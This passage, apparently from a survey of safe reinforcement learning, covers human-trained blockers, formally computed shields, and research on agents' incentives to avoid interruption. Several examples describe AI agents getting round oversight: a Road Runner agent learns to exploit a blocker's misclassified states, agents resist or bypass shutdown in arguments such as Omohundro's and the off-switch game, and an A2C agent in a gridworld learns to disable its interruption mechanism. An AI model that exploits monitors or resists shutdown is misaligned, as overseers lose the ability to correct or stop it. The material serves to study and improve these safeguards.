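|---|---|---|
| Agent draws its actions at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing chance raised the rate from about one attempt in 83 games to one in 13, so chance was not the main cause. Switching off learning lowered the rate in both rows. The researchers also tracked the probability that the agent gave to a catastrophic action after it had mastered Pong, and found that it kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. They concluded that the agent had to cause a catastrophe from time to time to relearn how bad it was. They ran this test only in Pong, so forgetting is a likely but unproven explanation for the other two games.

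The explanation came from Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A learning agent updates its network on recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a danger, its recent experience no longer includes that danger, and further updates can undo what it learned. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy game in which a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent quickly learned to stop in time, but with further training it went back to walking uphill regardless of where it stood, and fell.

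Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts how likely a catastrophe is within the next few steps. It trains on a permanent store of dangerous states, and the agent receives a penalty proportional to the predicted danger. This worked well in the toy game. In the Atari game Seaquest, however, the agent with the fear model earned more reward than a standard agent but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspected that it was trading lives for points. An agent can make that trade whenever a penalty lowers its reward but doesn't prevent the dangerous action, which is a reason to prefer blocking. Their method also needs real catastrophes to learn from, whereas the human overseer in *Trial without Error* labeled dangerous actions before they could cause a catastrophe.

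### The Road Runner failure

In Road Runner, a character that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where an agent that has not yet mastered Level 2 can earn more points. Learning agents were already known to exploit this quirk, which rewarded deaths that the researchers had defined as catastrophes.

An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and for a long time deaths were rare apart from a few brief spikes. After about 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found a situation that looked unlike the Blocker's training images and that the Blocker wrongly scored as safe. Dying there earned the agent reward, so it learned to do it repeatedly.

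Saunders and colleagues call this agent "adversarial", although it was not trying to defeat the Blocker. Its exploration was in effect a random search for the Blocker's mistakes, and the reward drew it toward the cases the Blocker got wrong. Ordinary tests of a classifier assume that future cases will resemble the training data, but here the cases changed as the agent learned. A low error rate on held-out examples was therefore weak evidence of safety.

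The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Part of the problem was evidently human error in the labels rather than the classifier's design. The rate was still not zero, and the correction came only after the agent had died many times, although the method was meant to avoid learning from accidents.

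The human phase had ended millions of frames before the failure began, so nobody was watching the agent. Saunders and colleagues suggest using several human phases instead of one, so that the overseer can label new kinds of situation as they appear. This would help if the overseer returned at the right time, but a schedule fixed in advance could easily miss a change as late and sudden as this one.

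The failure is easy to miss because the three-page version that Saunders and colleagues presented at a conference in 2018 covers only Pong and Space Invaders.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time their method would need for harder tasks. Their formula is

C = t × ρ × N

where C is the total time a person spends watching, t is the time per observation and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. The ratio ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each attempted catastrophe.

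In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The person watched about 20,000 frames (166 × 120), which took about 4.4 hours at 0.8 seconds each. Just 120 examples were enough because the rule was simple, and ρ was low because an untrained agent often enters the forbidden zone.

After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent at that stage would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 110 days of uninterrupted watching, or 333 eight-hour working days.

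Training a Blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the Blocker learns from attempted catastrophes and a careful agent seldom attempts one. The overseer spends nearly all the time confirming that harmless actions are harmless. Saunders and colleagues argue that a careful agent may still need a Blocker, because caution learned in one environment may not carry over perfectly to another. An agent with rare but serious lapses is also one that people might want to deploy.

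Self-driving cars show the same pattern. According to figures cited in Evans's later slides, Google's test cars drove 1,244 miles between interventions by the human driver in 2015 and 5,128 miles in 2016. Collecting 120 interventions would have taken about 150,000 miles of driving at the 2015 rate and 615,000 at the 2016 rate. Not every intervention prevents a catastrophe, so the distance per useful example would be longer still.

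The problem can arise even during the first hours of training. In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. When the overseer blocked its shots at the left barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It then rarely went near the other two barriers, so the Blocker got no examples of them. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours of labeling. They instead started some games with the agent in the center or at the right, and returned to the normal starting position after the human phase ended.

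A catastrophe can also be rare because it is hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, the character can die by walking off a ledge. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year. At the Pong experiment's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years. They concluded that their implementation would not scale to such games, let alone to richer environments.

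Handing over to a Blocker still takes far less human labor than watching throughout. In the conference version, Saunders and colleagues report that labeling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The lower figure fits if the 5 million includes frames the agent skipped, since it was set to act on only one frame in four. Either way, the Blocker replaced most of the human work, but only in a game where catastrophes happened early and often.

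The difficulty of sustaining human monitoring has remained a concern outside games. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "human bottleneck" in robot training, where fatigue, slow reactions and expense limit how long people can keep watch.

### The proposed remedies

Saunders and colleagues ended by listing techniques that might reduce the human labor required. Readers can use the formula to judge how much each could help.

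A more efficient classifier would reduce N, the number of examples it needs, but this cannot be enough for a careful agent. When ρ is 100,000, each example takes about 22 hours of watching, so even a Blocker that learned the rule from a single attempt would need five times the labor of the original Pong experiment.

Overseers could also explain why an action is catastrophic, so that the Blocker learns more from each label. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea on a simple taxi game and four Atari games in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Human trainers rated actions as good or bad and marked the objects on the screen that mattered. The system then blurred the rest of the image in various ways and trained the agent to make the same decision on each version. This reduced the number of human signals by over 30 percent. The figure may not carry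 over to a Blocker, because the trainers were teaching an agent to play rather than to recognize danger. If it did, it would shorten 110 days to about 77, plus any extra time the explanations took.

Agents that learn from less data would reach the ledges in Montezuma's Revenge sooner, which would shorten the wait for the first examples. But they would also learn to avoid catastrophes sooner, which would raise ρ, as Saunders and colleagues point out.

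A more promising approach is to reduce ρ directly by having the agent seek out catastrophes while the human is there to block them. The changed starting positions in Space Invaders were a small version of this. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed how large the gain can be in a related problem, finding the rare situations in which a trained agent fails. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid and fell only once in about 110,000 attempts, far too rarely to train a predictor of its falls. They trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and used it to choose difficult starting positions for the final version. In the typical case, finding a failure this way took 3,100 times fewer attempts than random testing. In a driving simulator, it took 198 times fewer.

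If even the smaller of these factors applied to a Blocker's training set, 110 days of watching would shrink to about 13 hours. However, the method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions, and Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient otherwise. They also worked in simulation, where a fall does no harm. In a real environment, preventing harm from an agent that looks for catastrophes would depend entirely on the overseer's attention, and the Road Runner labels showed that overseers make mistakes.

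Another proposal was to call on the human only when necessary. The overseer could take a break while the agent was far from danger or in familiar territory, and return when it was about to enter, for example, a new room in Montezuma's Revenge. If the environment allowed delays, the system could block an unfamiliar action and send it to a person to judge later. Saunders and colleagues required that the component deciding when to call the human never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which moves the demand for perfect reliability from the Blocker to that component.

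Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied mathematically whether an agent can meet such a demand. Their agent may ask a mentor what to do at any step, but it never observes how risky its own actions are. They measure its performance by subtracting its chance of finishing the whole run without a catastrophe from the mentor's chance. They first show that, in the worst case, any agent that asks less and less often as the run goes on is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

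The second result is more hopeful but needs two assumptions. An action the mentor would take in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, and the mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the gap and the rate of questions approach zero as the run gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) summarizes the idea as an agent that acts alone if the current state is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. Such a rule might have brought a person back in Road Runner, where the Blocker failed in a situation unlike its training examples, but only if the measure of similarity had detected the difference. The theorems do not show how many questions an agent would need in practice.

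The last suggestion was to use agents that learn a model of their environment. Such an agent could explore only the safe regions and use what it learned there to predict which actions would be catastrophic, without trying them. Saunders and colleagues compare this to the way chemists know to avoid certain substances even if no one has ever been exposed to them. This is the only remedy on the list that could entirely remove the need for attempted catastrophes. But the model would have to be accurate in the dangerous regions, where the agent has no experience. The shields that other researchers computed in the same year also relied on a model, but people wrote that model in advance.

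## Shields computed from written rules, 2017

About six weeks after Saunders and colleagues posted *Trial without Error* on July 17, 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues described a checker that needs no examples of harm. People write down what must never happen and how the environment can behave, and a program works out which actions are safe in each situation. The program finishes before the agent takes its first step, so the checker covers even the earliest exploration.

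Alshiekh and colleagues aimed to combine formal methods with reinforcement learning. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, could produce controllers that never broke a rule, but only with an accurate model of the environment, which is hard to obtain. Reinforcement learning could find good behavior without a model but offered no guarantees. The researchers had the shield enforce the rules and left the rest to the learner. For a self-driving car, the rules might cover lanes, red lights and speed limits, while the learner works out how to arrive quickly and still drive smoothly.

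The 2017 shields were adapted from an earlier shield for hardware designs, which needed only the rules because it could correct a circuit's outputs directly. An agent that operates a valve affects the water level only indirectly, so a shield that protects the level also needs a model of how the level responds to the valve.

### Rules for a water tank

The paper's main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 liters. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second when the valve is open, and none flows in when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out per second. The energy needed to keep the water warm depends on the water level, but the agent doesn't know how, and it has to learn to operate the valve in the way that uses the least energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

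Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Two others, F and U, mean "eventually" and "until". With one step per second, the rules are:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

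If the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, the third rule requires it to stay closed for the two steps after that, for three seconds in all. The fourth rule likewise requires the valve to stay open for three seconds once it opens.

All four are safety rules in the technical sense that any violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps. Once the tank has overflowed, for example, nothing later can undo the violation. "The drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" is also a safety rule, because after 30 minutes the drone has either arrived or broken the rule. "The drone must eventually reach its target" is not, because the drone might always arrive later. Shields of this kind enforce only safety rules. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a partial workaround, in which the shield keeps the drone from draining its battery so that it can still reach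 the target.

A standard procedure turns the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that processes events one at a time and stores only what it needs to detect a violation. For the tank, it tracks the valve's setting and whether the valve has held that setting for one second, two seconds, or three or more. This takes six states, plus an error state for violations. The automaton treats any level below 1 liter as dry and any level above 99 liters as an overflow, which leaves a one-liter margin at each end.

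### A coarse model

The second ingredient is the model, which the paper calls an abstraction. It divides the tank into 100 levels of one liter each and lists how the level can change in one second. With the valve closed, the level stays the same or falls by one. With the valve open, it stays the same or rises by one or two, because the inflow is always at least as large as the outflow.

The model leaves out probabilities and energy. It can be this crude because it only has to allow everything the real tank can do, and it may also allow things that never happen. A finite model can therefore represent an environment that has infinitely many states or that engineers know only approximately.

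### The safety game

The program then combines the two automata into a safety game. Each position in the game pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the model. In the tank game, a position records the water level and how long the valve has held its setting. Six valve states and 100 water levels give 600 positions. Two special positions, one for broken rules and one for events the model does not allow, bring the total to 602.

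At each step, the environment chooses any level the model allows, and the system chooses a valve setting. As with the hardware shields, the program has to find the winning region, the set of states from which the system can always avoid breaking a rule.

It does so by working backward from the losing positions, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains. It adds to the losing set every position from which the environment can force the game into that set, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The remaining positions are the winning region. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

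In the tank game, part of the calculation goes like this:

1. The level is between 1 and 2 liters, and the valve has been closed for two seconds. The rules require a third second, during which the level may fall below 1 liter. This position is lost.
2. The level is between 2 and 3 liters, and the valve has been closed for one second. It must stay closed, and a second later the game may be in the position just described. This position is lost too.
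3. The level is between 3 and 4 liters, and the valve has been open long enough to close again. If it closes, the game may reach the second position. If it stays open, the level cannot fall. The position is safe, but only as long as the valve stays open.

Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 1 liter per second, or 3 liters in total. Since at least 1 liter must remain, the shield forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 liters.

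The limit for opening follows in the same way. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, and if nobody uses any water, the tank can gain 3 × 2 = 6 liters in that time. Since 93 + 6 = 99, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. An alarm at 99 liters would not be enough. If the agent opened the valve at 96 liters, it would break no rule at first, but two seconds later the tank could be full and the valve would have to stay open for another second.

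Alshiekh and colleagues state the limits of 93 and 4 liters. Two more follow from the same flow rates. An open valve has to close above 97 liters, because one more second could add 2 liters. A valve that is already closed can stay closed below 4 liters, but it has to open below 2, because one more second could leave less than 1 liter. Once the valve has held its setting for three seconds, the shield therefore works as follows:

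| Valve | Water level in liters | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Below 4 | Only staying open |
| Open | 4 to 97 | Either setting |
| Open | Above 97 | Only closing |
| Closed | Below 2 | Only opening |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | Either setting |
| Closed | Above 93 | Only staying closed |

Within these limits, the agent can look for the cheapest level. An engineer could have worked out this table by hand, but the program finds such limits automatically, even when the rules interact in less obvious ways.

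### A list of safe actions or a correction

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If g is the current position in the game, l the latest observation and W the winning region, the list is

λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ(g, l, a) is the position that follows action a. In other words, the list contains every action that keeps the game in the winning region.

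A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first. If the chosen action keeps the game in the winning region, the shield passes it on. Otherwise, the shield substitutes one that does. Later papers use other names for the two types. Krasowski and colleagues call them action masking and action replacement, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls them pre-shielding and post-shielding.

A correcting shield is easier to add to an existing system because it works with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of permitted actions. Several common algorithms now have versions that can, and the learner still makes the final choice among safe actions. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) uses a preemptive shield because it leaves the agent the most freedom to explore.

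To restrict the agent less, Alshiekh and colleagues suggested that it submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single one. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action and picks one of its own only if every action on the list is unsafe. The agent can learn about several actions in one step, because each unsafe action ranked above the chosen one also receives a reward or penalty.

### What the proofs guarantee

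Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first, correctness, means that the agent never breaks a rule while the shield is active and always has at least one action available. The proof is a standard induction. The game starts in the winning region, and every action the shield permits keeps it there.

The second, minimal interference, is that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. If it blocks an action, the environment could have forced a violation after that action using only events the model allows. In an environment where each of those events has some chance of happening, the action would carry a risk that no later choice could remove. Nothing in the model or the observations so far rules out such an environment, so the shield has to block the action.

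"Minimal" therefore means minimal for a given model. Suppose the household with the water tank never uses more than half a liter per second. Closing the valve at 3.5 liters would then always be safe, since at least 2 liters would remain. The shield would still block it, because the model allows an outflow of one liter per second. A cruder model is easier to write, but it makes the shield block more harmless actions.

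The paper also shows that a learning algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process will still find the best safe policy behind a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. This holds only if the shield's way of picking substitutes does not change over time and the agent can observe the shield's state. In the tank example, an agent that saw only the water level would find that closing the valve worked only some of the time, depending on how long ago the valve had opened.

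### When the model is wrong

Both proofs assume that the model covers everything the environment can do. If the environment does something the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues count it as a win for the system and call the resulting position the "paradise state". This makes sense for the calculation, because otherwise the environment could win by doing something impossible, and no shield would exist.

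If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 3 liters in one second, which the model does not allow, the game moves to the paradise state, where every action counts as winning. A shield built exactly as the paper describes would then permit everything, just when the tank most needs protection. The proof is still valid because it covers only environments that fit the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a separate fallback, such as braking, landing or permitting only the safest available action, for situations outside the winning region.

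A model can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If it marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield lets the agent enter that state, and an agent that earns reward there will return. The Road Runner agent found the Blocker's mistakes in much the same way. A shield's mistakes, however, are in a written model that people can inspect.

A shield cannot prevent a danger that no action would avoid. For example, a car in traffic cannot guarantee that nobody will run into it. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers often weaken the rule in such cases, so that a collision does not count as a violation if another driver made it inevitable. The guarantee then covers only the agent's own conduct, and accidents can still happen.

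### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit colored regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15-by-9 grid, it also had to avoid an opponent that circled the center. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second.

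Only the agents without a shield ever had negative total rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. A large penalty did not make up for a missing shield. In the smaller grid, the unshielded agent with a large penalty never reached the top reward, although an unshielded agent with an ordinary penalty did. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths. Penalties helped in later tests by Krasowski and colleagues, so their effect evidently depends on the task.

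In the driving test, a car had to circle a block clockwise in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only information was whether each side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. This margin was generous, because a car driving straight at a wall can turn parallel to it in 12 steps while getting less than 25 pixels closer. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

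Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield for the water tank in less than a second. The two learning algorithms they tried both found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

Seaquest was the hardest test for the learner. The player controls a submarine that rescues divers, fights off enemies and has to surface for air. The researchers wrote two rules:

1. The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out.
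2. It must not surface while it has enough oxygen but has not yet picked up a diver.

The agent, a neural network, saw only the images on the screen. The shield received the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator's internal state, so it did not have to interpret images. With the shield, the agent broke neither rule and scored about the same as it did without it.

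This shows that a shield can protect a large neural network without any knowledge of how the network works, but not that a shield could work from the images the agent sees. That may not matter much for these two rules, since a real submarine has gauges for depth and oxygen. But enforcing a rule against hitting other vessels would first require recognizing them. The two rules also left out the enemies, which are a more varied danger and harder to model.

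Avoiding danger did not slow learning in any of these tests. One reason is that a shielded agent spends its time in safe states and gathers more experience there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cautions that shielding can also hinder learning, because visits to unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and a restrictive shield can keep it from finding the best policy.

The tests give little evidence of how well shields work with a poor model. The researchers used an exact model for both grid worlds, and in every test they had a simulator whose workings they could look up. They report how long the computer took but not how long people spent writing the models, so it is hard to judge their conclusion that the effort of building a model is "well-spent".

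### Where the knowledge of harm comes from

Saunders and colleagues relied on the overseer's case-by-case decisions to identify harm, while Alshiekh and colleagues used the written rules and the model. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs some approximate model of which actions are unsafe, but they argue that every method needs one if the permitted actions depend on the situation.

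By that standard, the Blocker is also an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, but it is learned from a person's decisions instead of written down. Human decisions and written rules suit different tasks, as one can see by imagining each method applied to the other's task.

A shield would have suited the Pong experiment well. The rule is simple, and the model needs only the paddle's height and speed. If the simulator had supplied these, nobody would have had to watch 20,000 frames.

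A human overseer would do worse with the water tank. Opening the valve at 95 liters looks harmless, but the rule on wear then makes an overflow unavoidable, and the tank overflows seconds later. To block the action in time, the overseer would have to do the same arithmetic as the program. Unlike the catastrophes in the Atari experiments, such an overflow is not locally avoidable.

In Road Runner, the rule that the character must not die on Level 1 would have been easy to write. The model would have been difficult to build, because it would have to cover every way the coyote can move. The overseer needed no such model and could see that the coyote was close, though the resulting Blocker was still imperfect.

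Building the model is therefore often harder than writing the rules, and it has remained the main obstacle to shielding. Krasowski and colleagues write that methods with hard guarantees do not apply where no suitable model exists, and *Automata Learning meets Shielding* notes that a complete and accurate model is rarely available. Its method learns a model from the agent's own experience, computes a shield from it and repeats both steps as more experience comes in. The early shields are based on little experience, so the method reduces violations during learning but does not prevent them all. It therefore gives up the main advantage of a shield written in advance, which is that it protects the agent from the first step onward.

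*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) deals with environments that stop behaving as the designers assumed. Its shield detects during operation that an assumption no longer holds and automatically rewrites its specification, weakening the goals only when necessary. This addresses the burst pipe problem, though the shield can react only after the assumption has failed. The paper's examples again include Seaquest.

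Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it was. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, compared with 602 positions for the water tank, although real applications may need far more. The same article lists obtaining a reliable model first among the open challenges. Könighofer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, still calls an accurate model the "central assumption" of the method in *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (2026).

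### Two communities?

The two 2017 papers had different backers. Saunders and colleagues received support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Alshiekh and colleagues received money from three US defense research bodies: the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Army Research Office. They also had funding from the US National Science Foundation, the Austrian Science Fund and a German university program.

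The two papers also draw on different earlier work. Neither cites the other, *Trial without Error* refers to no work on shields, and the shielding paper does not mention the earlier scheme of Abel and colleagues. Alshiekh and colleagues did know of research on human teachers for learning agents, and they describe the shield as a kind of teacher that steps in only when absolutely necessary.

The missing citations are weak evidence by themselves, since six weeks is a short time to notice a new paper. Both teams could have added citations in their published versions. Alshiekh and colleagues presented theirs at a conference in February 2018, still without citing Saunders and colleagues. They had dropped the preemptive shield, the bomb rule and Seaquest, and added a maze in the style of Pac-Man, which the shielded agent cleared from the first attempt. The three-page conference version by Saunders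 and colleagues followed in July 2018. It does not mention shields, but it has only ten references, so that omission is weak evidence too.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in 2025, still did not cite Saunders and colleagues among its 40 references. It acknowledges that others had similar ideas independently, and names Fulton and Platzer, who presented a related method based on automated proof at the same conference as Alshiekh and colleagues. It also cites a 2024 paper on "guaranteed safe AI", so its writers knew of at least some AI safety research.

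The two approaches probably began separately, but their research communities soon overlapped, and by 2021 at least one team had drawn on both. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) cites the published versions of both 2017 papers. The team built shields for Atari games, for which no complete model was available, by running the game's emulator a few steps ahead and checking where each action could lead. Three of the four team members were at Oxford, where most of the team behind *Trial without Error* had worked, and the Future of Humanity Institute funded part of the research.

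## Agents with a reason to avoid interruption, 2016 to 2019

Work on blockers and shields mainly concerned whether a checker would recognize danger. Other researchers studied how repeated interruptions would affect the agent. An agent that earns reward for finishing a task earns less if someone stops it halfway, so it may do better by avoiding the interruption. Stephen Omohundro had made a general version of this argument in 2008. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) summarizes it as the claim that a system cannot achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, once it no longer exists. A system can therefore have a reason to preserve itself even without a survival instinct.

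In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues showed that the obvious fix, rewarding a system for shutting down, works poorly at any reward size. According to Burden et al., a system resists shutdown if the reward is too small, and behaves badly enough to make its overseers press the shutdown button if the reward is too large. If the rewards are exactly balanced, the system has an incentive to take large risks, because shutdown lets it avoid the loss from a bad outcome. In 2016, one team looked for learning algorithms that ignore interruptions, while another looked for conditions under which an agent benefits from accepting them.

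### Learning that ignores interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If the two jobs take equally long, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The interventions changed the task even though the designers had set the rewards correctly.

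Orseau and Armstrong proposed that an interruption should override the agent's actions without changing its observations. The learning algorithm then processes the interruption as if the agent had temporarily followed a different policy. The effect on the agent depends on how it learns from actions it did not choose.

They compared two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. When the action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate toward a target:

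- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

The Q-learning target uses the value of the best next action, even if an interruption is about to force a different one. The Sarsa target uses the value of the forced action instead, so interruptions lower the estimates for the states where they happen.

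One of their proofs uses a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to state 2. Staying forever is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8. Moving on is worth 2 if nobody interferes. But overseers interrupt the agent in state 2, and it earns nothing on an interrupted step. If at least half of those interruptions take effect, moving on is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still values moving on at 2.

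Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy, leaving aside the forced actions, approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. They fix Sarsa with a small change. When an interruption forces an action, the modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead. They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealized agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could build that agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable learner must resist shutdown.

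The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it could not do if interruptions always worked. Pressing the button therefore works only with some probability, which rises toward 1 over time. Under one schedule the paper allows, 1 − 1/log t, the button would still fail about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. That might be tolerable for bringing a robot in from the rain, but not for preventing a catastrophe. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability could rise faster. They also note that a scheduled interruption, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, may need a different solution, because the agent should prepare for it.

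### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that takes its off switch into account and still has a reason not to bypass it. The agent is a robot whose objective is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take the action it is considering at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human, who knows what the action is worth, to permit it or switch the robot off.

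Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human. The table gives the robot's expected payoff for some invented probabilities.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the human never errs | Wait, if the human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

In the first row, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who is never wrong permits the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A human who is wrong 20 percent of the time stops some good actions and permits some bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.

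If the human never errs, waiting is never worse than acting, because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. A robot that is already certain gains nothing from this information, so any chance of human error makes waiting worse. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, waiting is better only if the human's error rate is below the robot's own chance of being wrong, which is 40 percent in the first row and 5 percent in the second.

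Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that deference is sometimes a mistake. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of errors, so the main result does not depend on those assumptions.

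In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but eventually made it less useful, so designers cannot simply make it as unsure as possible. The robot produced the most value when it was exactly as unsure as the evidence justified.

The result therefore depends on the robot having sound beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both figures are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The robot is uncertain about the action's value, but it does not consider −50 a possibility. Across all robots, the disaster happens 5 percent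 of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the largest possible gain of 2.

Adding a shutdown command to the example does not help if the faulty robot decides for itself whether to obey. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can get an average payoff of 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small verified module rather than on all of the robot's beliefs, much as it does in Simplex.

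Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already left errors in the robot's model to future work, and their theorem still holds for a robot without such errors. But people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, so Carey's objection greatly reduces the theorem's practical value.

The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent may also resist shutdown because it knows something the human does not, even if their goals match.

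### Tests in grid worlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind turned several of these theoretical problems into small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each environment had a reward that the agent received and a hidden performance score that measured what the designers wanted.

In the off-switch environment, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal at the end of a corridor. One cell in the corridor stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the 100-step episode ends. A button off the direct path disables this mechanism. The agent loses 100 points in an interrupted episode, so even a fairly long detour to the button raises its expected score, but the designers wanted the agent to ignore the button.

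The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the results of its own current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not learn to press it, which matched the prediction of Orseau and Armstrong's theory. This result required a small change to Rainbow's code so that when the mechanism replaced the agent's move "left" with "up", Rainbow learned from "up", the move that was carried out. Otherwise it would have learned that "left" leaves it stuck. The theoretical guarantee can therefore fail because of one detail in how the software records an action.

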